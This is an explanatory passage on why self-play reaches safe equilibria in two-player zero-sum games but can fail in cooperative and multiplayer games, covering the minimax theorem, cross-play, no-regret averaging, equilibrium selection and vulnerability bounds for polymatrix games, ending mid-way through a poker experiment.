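# Equilibrium selection and why pure self-play fails in general-sum and cooperative games

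## What are self-play, equilibrium and a general-sum game?

In self-play, a computer program learns a game by playing against copies of itself, or alongside them, and learning from the results. It needs no record of human games, only the rules and enough computing power to play a great many times. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a program called AlphaZero this way in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero started from random play and within 24 hours was stronger than any human at chess, Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. It lost no games in a 100-game match against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program.

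Chess, Go and shogi all have two players with opposite interests. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on the methods behind programs that play such games, uses two-player games of this sort as its model case. Many other games have more players, or players who do better by working together, and self-play has worked much less consistently in those games.

### Games, policies and equilibrium

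In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player, which is a number that measures how good the result is for that player. Chess is a game in this sense, and so is a meeting between two drivers on an unmarked road. Each driver can keep left or keep right. If both make the same choice, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. If they choose differently, they block each other and each gets 0.

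| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First driver keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff, the second number the second driver's.

A policy (game theorists more often say "strategy") is a complete rule for choosing actions in every situation in the game. The drivers face only one situation, so "keep left" is a complete policy, whereas a chess policy would need a move for every possible position. A mixed policy gives each action a probability, such as left seven times in ten, and its payoff is an average over the possible results. Mixed policies are useful in poker, where a player who bets only on strong hands soon becomes predictable.

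A best response is a policy that gets the highest possible score against given policies of the other players. Suppose the other driver keeps left with probability $p$. Keeping left then earns $p$ on average and keeping right earns $1-p$, so left is the best response whenever $p$ is above one half. At one half, both actions earn the same, so any policy is a best response.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. Write $\pi_i$ for player $i$'s policy, $\pi_{-i}$ for everyone else's, and $u_i$ for player $i$'s average payoff. The condition is that for every player $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi'_i$,

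$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \ge u_i(\pi'_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

Nash proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium if players may randomize over their actions. Many games have several. The driving game has three: both drivers keep left, both keep right, or both toss a fair coin. The psychology paper *Virtual bargaining* lists the same three for a game in which two players try to match heads or tails.

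In the coin-tossing equilibrium, the drivers block each other half the time and average only 0.5 each. Neither can do better by changing policy alone, so this still counts as an equilibrium, which shows that an equilibrium need not be a good result for anybody. Equilibrium is also a property of the whole set of policies. "Keep left" is an excellent policy in one equilibrium of this game and useless in another, and a driver can't tell from the policy itself which equilibrium is in force on this road.

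### Four kinds of game

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Strictly, the payoffs add up to zero in a "zero-sum" game and to some fixed total in a "constant-sum" game. The difference doesn't matter here, because adding the same amount to all of a player's payoffs changes none of that player's best responses. A player who follows an equilibrium policy in these games has a guaranteed result against any opponent, a special property that John von Neumann proved in 1928 as the minimax theorem.

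Six friends playing poker for money are also in a zero-sum game, since every coin one of them wins is a coin another loses. But with three or more players, some can gain together at the expense of others, which is impossible in a two-player zero-sum game. If three people divide ten coins by majority vote, for example, any two of them can gain at the expense of the third, and the rules don't determine which two will pair up.

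In a cooperative game all players receive the same payoff. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls these common-payoff games. The two drivers are playing one, and so are two friends who have lost each other in a city and must each guess where the other will go to look. (Nash used "cooperative game" for something else, a game in which players can form coalitions that an umpire enforces. Economists still use the word in that older sense.)

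Most dealings between people are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests only partly overlap. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from heavy traffic. One driver needs to cross several lanes. A second driver would make room, but only if the first moves on through the gap instead of staying in it. Both drivers benefit from this arrangement, but the first would benefit more by breaking it and staying in the gap.

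General-sum games, whose payoffs need not add up to any fixed total, include both cooperative and mixed-motive games. The von Neumann guarantee requires a fixed total and exactly two sides, so being zero-sum is not enough to guarantee that self-play works in a game. Diplomacy, for example, is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) classes the version without talking as zero-sum, and the scoring supports this, since the surviving players in a draw share a single point. Yet a player's units can support a neighbour's attack, and allies can gain together while the other players lose.

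The number of sides matters more here than the number of players. The video game Dota 2 pits two teams against each other, and *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) treats it as equivalent to a two-player game because teammates share all their information.

### The self-play loop

AlphaZero is a clear example of self-play. Its neural network takes in a board position and predicts the final result (the value) and a probability for each possible move (the policy). Some systems train separate value and policy networks, but in AlphaZero they are two branches of a single network. Silver and colleagues describe the training as follows.

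1. The network starts with random settings, so its predictions are worthless and its moves arbitrary.
2. The program plays a game against itself, choosing the moves for both sides. Before each move it runs a search: it explores many possible continuations, guided by the network's two outputs, and arrives at a revised set of move probabilities. It picks its move from these.
3. When the game ends, the program scores it by the rules: $z = +1$ for a win, 0 for a draw, $-1$ for a loss.
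4. For positions from such games, the training procedure adjusts the network so that its prediction $v$ moves towards the actual result $z$, and its move probabilities $p$ move towards the probabilities $q$ that the search produced. Leaving aside a small term that keeps the network's settings from growing too large, the quantity to minimise is

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a q_a \log p_a,$$

where the sum runs over the possible moves $a$.

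5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The loop improves the network because the search looks ahead and tends to choose slightly better moves than the network would alone. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes the training data as a queue, in which games with these better moves keep replacing older ones. The network learns from them, which makes the next round of searching better. AlphaZero went through 700,000 rounds of adjustment, each on a batch of 4,096 positions, and overtook Stockfish after about four hours.

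In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) also count play against an agent's past versions as self-play. AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, generated its training games with its best version so far, and a newer version took over only after beating that earlier version by a set margin.

All this determines what the loop optimises. Every result $z$ comes from a game among copies, so the value network learns to predict how a game will end if everyone at the board plays roughly as the program currently does. For cooperative games, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write the objective of self-play for two players as

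$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi^1, \pi^2).$$

Here $J$ is the average shared payoff, and $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, both produced by the same training. The formula has no term for partners from outside that training. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, point out that using self-play always means choosing copies of the learner as training partners, and that agents the learner meets later may behave very differently.

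Language is probably the clearest example. Bakhtin and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that in a cooperative game with free conversation, a program trained only with its copies would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Any code the copies share earns the same payoff.

### Self-play and cross-play scores

Suppose two laboratories separately train programs on the driving game. Early in run A, the program happens to keep left slightly more than half the time. Left is then the best response, so training makes the program keep left more often until it always does. In run B, the program happens to keep right slightly more often at first and ends up always keeping right. Each run has reached a Nash equilibrium with the highest payoff in the game. The next table gives each driver's payoff for every pairing of the finished programs.

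| | Second driver from run A | Second driver from run B |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver from run A** | 1 | 0 |
| **First driver from run B** | 0 | 1 |

The self-play score is the average of the cells in which both drivers come from the same run, here 1. The cross-play score is the average of the other cells, here 0. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the general version for $S$ training runs. With $J_{ij}$ as the payoff when run $i$ supplies the first player and run $j$ the second,

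$$\text{self-play} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_i J_{ii}, \qquad \text{cross-play} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} J_{ij}.$$

A large gap between self-play and cross-play scores means the programs rely on conventions that only their training partners share. A convention is a regular way of acting that each player follows because the others do, even though another way would have worked about as well. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, Hu and colleagues found that one leading method averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play.

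A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores is harder to interpret, since incompetent programs can do equally badly with every partner. Wolski and colleagues therefore excluded 11 of their 22 versions of a training method because their self-play scores were too low. They wanted to know whether cross-play between runs of the same code is too easy a test, since real strangers will have written their own code. Among the 11 remaining versions, the average score was 4.89 when both partners came from the same version and 4.85 when they came from different ones, a difference well within the margin of error. This gives some support to the usual test, but it covers only one game and one training method, which was designed for unfamiliar partners.

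The two averages are also designed for cooperative games, where all players receive the same payoff. In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so averaging them doesn't measure how well anyone plays. The useful measurement is how well one agent does when it didn't train with any of the other players.

Scores in cooperative games do not always collapse when strangers play together. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) put two language models from 2025 into mixed Hanabi teams. Teams made up only of the stronger model had averaged 14.9 points and teams of the weaker model 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. The evidence is preliminary, and these models had learned from human writing, whereas the programs that Hu and colleagues tested had learned Hanabi by playing with copies of themselves. So a high score among copies can carry over to strangers hardly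 at all, in part, or in full, as the minimax theorem guarantees for an equilibrium policy in chess.

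## Why is any equilibrium safe in a two-player zero-sum game?

"Keep left" was worth 1 or 0 depending on where the other driver had learned to drive. An equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game doesn't carry this risk. If two laboratories separately train programs to equilibrium in such a game, each program will score, on average, the same against the other as it did against its own copies.

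### The minimax theorem

The reason goes back to *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928), in which John von Neumann asked how a player can get the best possible result in a game with any number of players. According to *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001), von Neumann could prove nothing about optimal play in the general case, so he turned to two-player games.

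Write $u(x,y)$ for the first player's average payoff when the first player follows policy $x$ and the second follows $y$. The second player gets $-u(x,y)$, so the first player wants $u$ high and the second wants it low. Suppose the first player has to announce a policy before the second player chooses one. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and $-1$ for a loss, announcing "rock" gives the first player $-1$, because the opponent will answer with paper. Announcing "each move with probability one third" does no harm, because wins, draws and losses are then equally likely whatever the opponent does.

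Von Neumann proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game is like this. Once players may use mixed policies, it makes no difference who has to announce first:

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y) = v.$$

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee by announcing a strategy first. The middle is what the first player gets when the second player has to announce first and chooses optimally. Both equal $v$, the value of the game.

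An equilibrium policy secures this value. Let $(x,y)$ be an equilibrium. Since $y$ is a best response to $x$, the second player can't push $u$ any lower by switching to another policy $y'$, and therefore

$$u(x,y') \ge u(x,y) \quad \text{for every } y'.$$

If the opponent departs from $y$, the first player does at least as well as before. (In the driving game, by contrast, a partner who departs from the equilibrium hurts both drivers.) The equilibrium payoff is also exactly $v$. It can't be higher, because $x$ guarantees it and $v$ is the most that any policy can guarantee. The same argument for the second player shows that it can't be lower.

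In a balanced game, where $v$ is zero, an equilibrium player therefore does not lose on average to any opponent. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute the success of self-play in chess, Go and two-player poker to this.

### Parts of different equilibria fit together

A game may have several equilibria, and two training runs may reach different ones. Suppose one run ends at $(x,y)$ and another at $(x',y')$. Then

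$$u(x,y) \ge u(x',y) \ge u(x',y') \ge u(x,y') \ge u(x,y).$$

Each step uses one best response:

- $u(x,y) \ge u(x',y)$, because $x$ is the first player's best response to $y$.
- $u(x',y) \ge u(x',y')$, because $y'$ is the second player's best response to $x'$, and the second player wants $u$ to be low. Replacing $y'$ with $y$ can't lower it.
- $u(x',y') \ge u(x,y')$, because $x'$ is the first player's best response to $y'$.
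- $u(x,y') \ge u(x,y)$, because $y$ is the second player's best response to $x$, so replacing it with $y'$ can't lower $u$.

The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all four payoffs are equal. The pairs that combine one policy from each equilibrium are also equilibria. For $(x',y)$, no policy can earn more than $v$ against $y$, and no policy can hold $x'$ below $v$, so neither player can gain by changing policy.

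Nash called this property the interchangeability condition and noted that two-player zero-sum games always satisfy it. One of his examples of a game that doesn't is a harsher version of the driving game, in which both players get 1 if they match and $-10$ if they don't. Each way of matching is an equilibrium, but if one player follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, both get $-10$. Tossing a fair coin is a cautious policy in this game also, and it averages $-4.5$ against every partner.

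### A safe policy can still miss opportunities

All equilibrium policies guarantee the same value, but some earn more than others when the opponent makes mistakes. In the following game, the numbers are the first player's payoffs.

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom row** | 0 | 1 |

The value is 0 because the second player can hold the first to 0 by always choosing the first column, and either row guarantees the first player at least 0. Both rows are therefore equilibrium policies. But if the second player mistakenly chooses the second column one time in ten, the bottom row earns 0.1 on average and the top row still earns 0.

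Self-play may never find this difference. Once the copy playing the opponent has learned to avoid the second column, both rows earn 0 in every training game, so training does not favor the bottom row.

A game with only one equilibrium has a similar problem. Against someone who always plays rock, the equilibrium policy in rock-paper-scissors averages 0, while always playing paper wins every round. Kjeldsen mentions the old criticism that the minimax solution is too defensive because it is only the best a player can do in the worst case. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, also list as a drawback that a real opponent may not be trying to do the most damage.

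### Naive self-play can go in circles

These guarantees apply only to a policy that has reached an equilibrium, and training each new version to beat the previous one does not always lead there. Suppose a program starts by playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, and each new version is a best response to the last. The second version plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version beats its predecessor, but the fourth is no better than the first.

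*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) traces the problem to self-play's assumption that a version that beats the latest one also beats all earlier ones. This assumption fails when strategies beat each other in a cycle, which often happens when players move simultaneously or hide information from each other, as in poker and the video game StarCraft.

Smaller steps don't fix this. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied a broad family of learning rules that gradually shift probability towards actions with better results. When two such learners play each other in a zero-sum game like rock-paper-scissors, their policies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often, from almost every starting point.

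### Why the average policy converges

The solution is to use the average of the policies instead of the latest one. This depends on regret, which is how much more per round a player would have earned by using the best single policy throughout against the opponent's actual moves. *Minimax Theorem via No-Regret Learning* (Zhao and de Raaij, 2026) gives the example of a commuter who picks a route each day and compares the result with the route that turned out fastest on average. An algorithm is called no-regret if its regret shrinks to zero or below as the rounds go on, whatever the opponent does.

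Freund and Schapire describe a simple one.

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, play each action with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the round, work out the loss $\ell$ that each action would have suffered, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiply its weight by $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is a fixed number below 1. Actions that would have done badly lose weight fastest.

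With $n$ actions, $T$ rounds and a suitable $\beta$, the average regret is at most

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{T}} + \frac{\ln n}{T}.$$

For the three actions of rock-paper-scissors and 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.015.

Now let both players learn this way, as in self-play. Call their average policies $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, and let $\bar{u}$ be the first player's average payoff over all the rounds. The first player's regret is at most $\varepsilon$, so no fixed policy would have earned more than $\bar{u} + \varepsilon$ against the second player's moves. Facing those moves one after another gives the same average as facing $\bar{y}$. The same holds for the second player with the signs reversed. This gives two inequalities:

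$$\max_x u(x,\bar{y}) \le \bar{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \min_y u(\bar{x},y) \ge \bar{u} - \varepsilon.$$

Subtracting one from the other removes $\bar{u}$:

$$\max_x u(x,\bar{y}) - \min_y u(\bar{x},y) \le 2\varepsilon.$$

The value $v$ lies between the two terms on the left, so $\bar{x}$ guarantees at least $v - 2\varepsilon$ against any opponent, and $\bar{y}$ holds any opponent to at most $v + 2\varepsilon$. As training goes on, the pair of average policies approaches equilibrium, even if the latest policies keep cycling. Freund and Schapire used a closely related argument to prove von Neumann's theorem.

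The subtraction works because one player's average payoff is the negative of the other's, so the same $\bar{u}$ appears in both inequalities. In other games, no-regret learning in general leads only to a looser kind of equilibrium, in which the players' actions may be correlated.

Low regret matters as well as averaging. The crude loop above plays each move a third of the time, which happens to be the equilibrium of ordinary rock-paper-scissors. If a win with rock paid double, the equilibrium would be to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each. The crude loop would still average a third each, and an opponent who always played rock would win an average of a third of a point per round against that mix.

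### Which equilibrium does training reach?

Averaging is awkward for large neural networks because training produces the latest policy, not the average. A newer family of methods makes the latest policy converge by penalising it for moving away from a reference policy. With a fixed reference and a strong enough penalty, the policy gradually stops circling and settles at a compromise between a high score and closeness to the reference. The method then resets the reference to the current policy and repeats, and the compromises approach a true equilibrium. This method, regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), grew out of *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020), and DeepNash used it to reach master level at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces.

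The penalty also determines which equilibrium the program reaches when there are several. In *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, Leal (2026) compared R-NaD with older methods on games small enough to work out every equilibrium exactly. One was Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and a single bet, in which the first player loses 1/18 per hand on average if both sides play optimally. The first player can bluff with the lowest card at any rate from zero to one third and still be in equilibrium. R-NaD ended with a bluffing rate of 0.180, close to the rate of 0.201 in the equilibrium that spreads its probabilities most evenly. CFR+, a no-regret method that uses the average policy, ended at 0.068. Without a penalty or averaging, the latest policy failed to converge in four of the six games.

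Leal then generated 180 random games with extra rows that, like the top row in the table above, pay the same whatever the opponent does. Both methods converged in 162 of them. R-NaD reached the most evenly spread equilibrium every time, while CFR+ stopped at a less even one in 94% of cases.

The most even equilibrium is not generally the best one against weak opponents. In Kuhn poker, R-NaD's policy earned up to 0.018 more per hand than CFR+'s against opponents who folded or called too often. In two of the other games, CFR+'s policy did better against 17 of the 25 flawed opponents that Leal tried.

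The even spread comes from the reference, which initially gave every action the same probability. In *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026), Leal started the reference at a chosen equilibrium instead, and training usually ended at or very near it. When the program's own policy began at a bluffing rate of 0.05 and the reference at 0.30, training ended at 0.30. When the two were swapped, it ended at 0.05. But in one game, aiming for 0.32 led to a different equilibrium, at about 0.19.

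So the choice among equilibria can depend on a setting that has nothing to do with future opponents. In Kuhn poker, every policy that Leal steered to lost about 1/18 per hand in the worst case, as the theorem requires, so the choice did not affect worst-case losses. These games have at most a dozen decision points, and Leal presents the rule linking reference to equilibrium as an approximation, without a proof. It remains open how closely a large network trained on sampled games would follow the rule.

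### The limits of the guarantee

Training in a large game reaches an equilibrium only approximately, so the guarantee is weaker. A player who chooses rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each will lose an average of 0.1 per round to an opponent who always plays paper. Researchers call this weakness exploitability, and a good record against people doesn't rule it out, since they may never try the moves a program handles badly. The agent that Bakhtin and colleagues describe as superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy could still be exploited.

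The guarantee also applies only to average scores. An equilibrium player still loses a third of rock-paper-scissors rounds on average. In a game that favours the opponent, such as Kuhn poker for the player who acts first, playing the equilibrium only limits the average loss.

Most importantly, the guarantee requires exactly two sides. If the second player deviates from the equilibrium and loses by it, the first player must gain, because there is no one else to gain. With a third player, the deviation can hurt the first player too, while the third gains. When two teams count as the two players, as in Dota 2, the guarantee applies to the policy of the whole team. A program that plays alongside four strangers instead of its own team no longer has the guarantee.

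## What goes wrong in other games, and why did six-player poker escape it?

The proof that equilibrium policies fit together assumes that the second player wants the first player's payoff to be low. In the driving game, where both drivers get 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, the second player wants it to be high. Let $(x,y)$ be the equilibrium in which both keep left and $(x',y')$ the one in which both keep right. The proof's chain of inequalities,

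$$u(x,y) \ge u(x',y) \ge u(x',y') \ge u(x,y') \ge u(x,y),$$

then reads $1 \ge 0 \ge 1 \ge 0 \ge 1$. It fails wherever it relies on the second player's best response. Keeping right ($y'$) is still the best response to $x'$, but it now raises $u$, so replacing it with $y$ lowers $u$ from 1 to 0.

### A third player is enough

Players don't need shared interests for this to happen. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies a three-player voting game whose payoffs always add up to zero. Each player votes 0 or 1. If all three agree, everyone gets 0. Otherwise, the two players in the majority get 1/2 each and the third gets $-1$.

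"Everyone votes 0" and "everyone votes 1" are both equilibria, because a player who switches alone ends up in the minority. A program that has learned to vote 0 will lose 1 in every game against two players who have learned to vote 1.

Tossing a coin is the most cautious policy, but it still loses an average of 0.5 per game against two players who always vote the same way as each other. No policy can guarantee a better result, because the other two players can both cast the opposite of whichever vote a program casts at least half the time. By contrast, in a two-player zero-sum game with the same rules for both sides, an equilibrium policy guarantees an average of at least 0.

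Ge and colleagues also ran self-play on this game. They fixed the two opponents to vote 1 with probability 0.51, so that always voting 1 earned about 0.01 per game and always voting 0 lost about 0.01. Of 100 self-play runs from scratch, 52 ended on the losing vote. When self-play started from a perfect imitation of the opponents, 48 of 100 runs still ended on the losing vote. The opponents were so close to an even split that the copies settled on one vote or the other by chance. A learner that trained against the opponents' actual policy, instead of against copies of itself, found the winning vote every time.

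Apart from the problem of several equilibria, an equilibrium strategy in a game with more than two players can lose when the opponents aren't playing an equilibrium. Ge and colleagues built another zero-sum game in which 30 players each choose A, B or C. If more than a fifth choose A, B beats A and C, and A beats C. Otherwise C beats both A and B. In self-play the copies always ended up choosing C, which is an equilibrium because C wins when nobody chooses A. The researchers then put the trained program among opponents who chose A about 40% of the time and B about 60%. It lost 12.67 per game on average, while a player who always chose B would have won 1. These opponents weren't playing an equilibrium, which in a two-player zero-sum game could not have hurt the program.

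Some games even have infinitely many equilibria, and combining strategies from different ones may not produce an equilibrium. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) gives the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Spacing the players evenly is an equilibrium, and rotating them all by the same amount gives another. If each player separately computes one of these equilibria and takes a place in it, the resulting points are unlikely to be evenly spaced.

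### Offense-Defense

Offense-Defense, a game from MacQueen and Wright, shows how an equilibrium policy can lose when the other players change theirs. Player 0 either relaxes or defends. Player 1 attacks either player 0 or player 2, and player 2 attacks either player 0 or player 1. An attack on player 0 transfers $\beta$ from player 0 to the attacker unless player 0 defends. If player 1 attacks player 2 while player 2 attacks player 0, player 1 takes $\beta$ from player 2, and the same holds with their roles reversed. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, the attacks cancel out.

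The table gives the payoffs of players 0, 1 and 2, in that order, when player 0 relaxes.

| | Player 2 attacks player 0 | Player 2 attacks player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 attacks player 0** | $-2\beta,\ \beta,\ \beta$ | $-\beta,\ 0,\ \beta$ |
| **Player 1 attacks player 2** | $-\beta,\ \beta,\ 0$ | $0,\ 0,\ 0$ |

The bottom right cell is an equilibrium. Player 0 has no reason to defend, because nobody is attacking. If player 1 attacks player 0 instead, it wins $\beta$ from player 0 and loses $\beta$ to player 2, so it gains nothing. The same is true of player 2.

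Now suppose players 1 and 2 both switch to attacking player 0, who keeps relaxing. Each attacker gains $\beta$ and player 0 loses $2\beta$. If only player 1 switches, player 0 still loses $\beta$, which goes to player 2, and player 1's payoff doesn't change.

Player 0 could have avoided this by defending, which always earns 0. But as long as the copies playing 1 and 2 attack each other, defending and relaxing earn the same, so training does not favour defence. In a two-player zero-sum game, a tie between equilibrium policies can lead a program to miss extra winnings against a weak opponent, but here it can leave player 0 with less than the equilibrium payoff.

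### Losing the shared history

Self-play has reached an equilibrium in the cases so far, but no-regret learning doesn't guarantee a Nash equilibrium with three players, or with two whose interests overlap. It guarantees only that the record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, which may require the players to coordinate their moves.

Let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over combinations of actions, one action for each player. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every fixed action $a'_i$,

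$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}[u_i(a_i, a_{-i})] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}[u_i(a'_i, a_{-i})].$$

In words, no player would do better on average by ignoring $\mu$ and always playing the same action while the others carried on as before. A correlated equilibrium is stricter, because it requires that no player would do better on average by switching actions even after learning which action was drawn for them from $\mu$. The usual example is a traffic light, which shows green to one driver and red to the other, and both do best to obey. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players choose independently.

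No-regret learning leads to the coarse version almost by definition. The inequality above means that no player has any regret. So if every player's regret is low, the record of all the rounds, treated as a distribution over combinations of actions, satisfies the inequality with a small error.

Players can use their shared history to coordinate, just as they can use a traffic light. Suppose two copies playing the driving game both keep left in odd rounds and both keep right in even rounds. They score 1 every time, and neither has any regret, since keeping to one side throughout would have averaged only 0.5 against the partner's moves. But each copy's average policy is to keep left half the time and right half the time. If the copies play these average policies independently, they match only half the time, so their average score falls to 0.5.

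The loss can be worse in a game MacQueen and Wright describe, where two players choose $a$ or $b$ and each loses 1 if they fail to match. Matching on $a$ pays the first player 1 and the second player 0, and matching on $b$ does the opposite. If they match on each action half the time, both average 0.5, and this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. If they instead choose independently, each playing $a$ and $b$ half the time, both average $-0.25$. These independent policies aren't a Nash equilibrium, because the first player could raise that average to 0 by always playing $a$.

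Self-play doesn't have to produce such habits. Two programs learning the driving game may settle on one side, and then they have no coordination of this kind to lose. But low regret alone doesn't rule such habits out.

Computing a Nash equilibrium directly would make the policies independent from the start, but this is hard in general with three or more players. Three-player Kuhn poker uses only four cards and allows a single bet, yet *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) describes it as "far from trivial to analyze". A Nash equilibrium also would not have helped in the voting game or in Offense-Defense.

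### Vulnerability

MacQueen and Wright use a quantity they call vulnerability to measure how much a trained policy can lose when new players take the others' places. Let $\pi$ be the set of policies that come out of training, one per player and each taken on its own, and let $\Pi'_{-i}$ be the set of policies that the other players might turn out to use. The vulnerability of player $i$ is

$$\mathrm{Vul}_i(\pi, \Pi'_{-i}) = u_i(\pi) - \min_{\pi'_{-i} \in \Pi'_{-i}} u_i(\pi_i, \pi'_{-i}).$$

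A policy's vulnerability is its payoff with the original partners minus its payoff with the worst possible replacements. An equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game has a vulnerability of 0. "Keep left" has a vulnerability of 1 in the driving game, and "relax" has a vulnerability of $2\beta$ in Offense-Defense.

The result depends heavily on the choice of $\Pi'_{-i}$. Including every possible policy gives the worst case, while including only the policies that other self-play runs would produce is closer to a cross-play test. The definition starts from the policies after separation, so it doesn't count any loss the players suffered from losing their shared history.

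### Games made of two-player games

MacQueen and Wright then looked for games with several players in which vulnerability must be low. They started from polymatrix games, in which every pair of players plays a two-player game of its own. Each player chooses one policy, uses it against everyone, and adds up the payoffs:

$$u_i(\pi) = \sum_{j \ne i} u_{ij}(\pi_i, \pi_j).$$

In a constant-sum polymatrix game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Offense-Defense is one of these games because each attack moves $\beta$ between two players.

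Correlation does no harm in such games. Cai, Candogan and colleagues proved in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* (2016) that any coarse correlated equilibrium of these games becomes a Nash equilibrium when each player follows their own part of it independently. A player who switches to a fixed action collects a separate payoff against each opponent, so coordination among those opponents doesn't affect the total. No such switch is profitable in a coarse correlated equilibrium, so each player's best reply to the independent policies earns at most what that player earned in training. It also earns at least as much as the policy it replaces. Since the training payoffs and the independent policies' payoffs add up to the same fixed total, no player can gain by switching.

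Cai and colleagues also point out that the other advantages of two-player zero-sum games don't carry over. Different equilibria can give a player different payoffs, and combining strategies from different equilibria doesn't always produce another equilibrium. An equilibrium policy also isn't always safe, as we saw earlier in Offense-Defense.

Offense-Defense lacks a property that MacQueen and Wright call subgame stability. Player 1 gains nothing in the full game by attacking a relaxed player 0, but would gain $\beta$ if the two-player game between them were played by itself. Only the threat from player 2 deters player 1, and player 0 relies on that threat. A game is subgame stable if its equilibria don't depend on such threats, so that players in equilibrium overall are also close to equilibrium in every pairwise game. The number $\gamma$ is the most that any player could gain by switching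 strategies in a single pairwise game.

Suppose a constant-sum polymatrix game has $n$ players and this level of stability. In each pairwise game the payoffs have a fixed total, so an opponent who can gain at most $\gamma$ by switching can lower player $i$'s payoff by at most $\gamma$. Payoffs add up across opponents, so the opponents can do no extra damage by working together. Player $i$'s vulnerability is therefore at most $(n-1)\gamma$. In Offense-Defense $n$ is 3 and $\gamma$ is $\beta$, so the limit is $2\beta$, which is exactly what player 0 can lose.

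Most games don't split up this neatly, so the full theorem allows for an error $\delta$. Suppose there is a constant-sum polymatrix game whose payoffs never differ from the real ones by more than $\delta$, and that its equilibria, including slightly inexact ones, are stable to within $\gamma$. Then any policy that no-regret self-play converges to satisfies

$$\mathrm{Vul}_i \le (n-1)\gamma + 2\delta,$$

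whatever the other players do. The error counts twice because vulnerability is a difference between two payoffs, and each can be off by $\delta$.

A second version of the theorem requires a good match only among the policies that self-play produces. To show why this helps, MacQueen and Wright invented a game called Bad Card. A player with a bad card who stays in the hand loses $\beta$ if at least one of two opponents also stays in, and wins $\beta$ only if both fold. This payoff can't be a sum of separate payoffs against each opponent, because the effect of one opponent's folding depends on what the other does. But folding a good card is a mistake, and once those moves are removed, the game splits exactly into pairwise games. The second version's limit covers only opponents who also learned by self-play.

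### Tests on small poker games

Three-player Kuhn poker does have incompatible equilibria. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, worked out an infinite family of them by hand. In this family, the second player can bet more or less often with a weak card without changing their own result, and all three players remain in equilibrium. Betting more often moves up to 1/96 of a chip per hand from the first player to the third.

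When Szafron and colleagues then combined a second player from one part of the family with a third player from another, the second player's average loss rose from 1/48 of a chip per hand to 1/32. So interchangeability fails in this simplified form of poker, but the extra loss in this example is about a hundredth of a chip per hand, in a game where every player puts in one chip before the betting starts.

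MacQueen and Wright tested a larger game, three-player Leduc poker, which has eight cards, two rounds of betting, one private card per player and one card that everyone can see. They trained 900 sets of policies, in 30 groups of 30, by self-play with CFR+, a no-regret method, from different random starting points. For each group, a second program searched for a constant-sum polymatrix game that was both stable and close to Leduc poker for the policies in that group.

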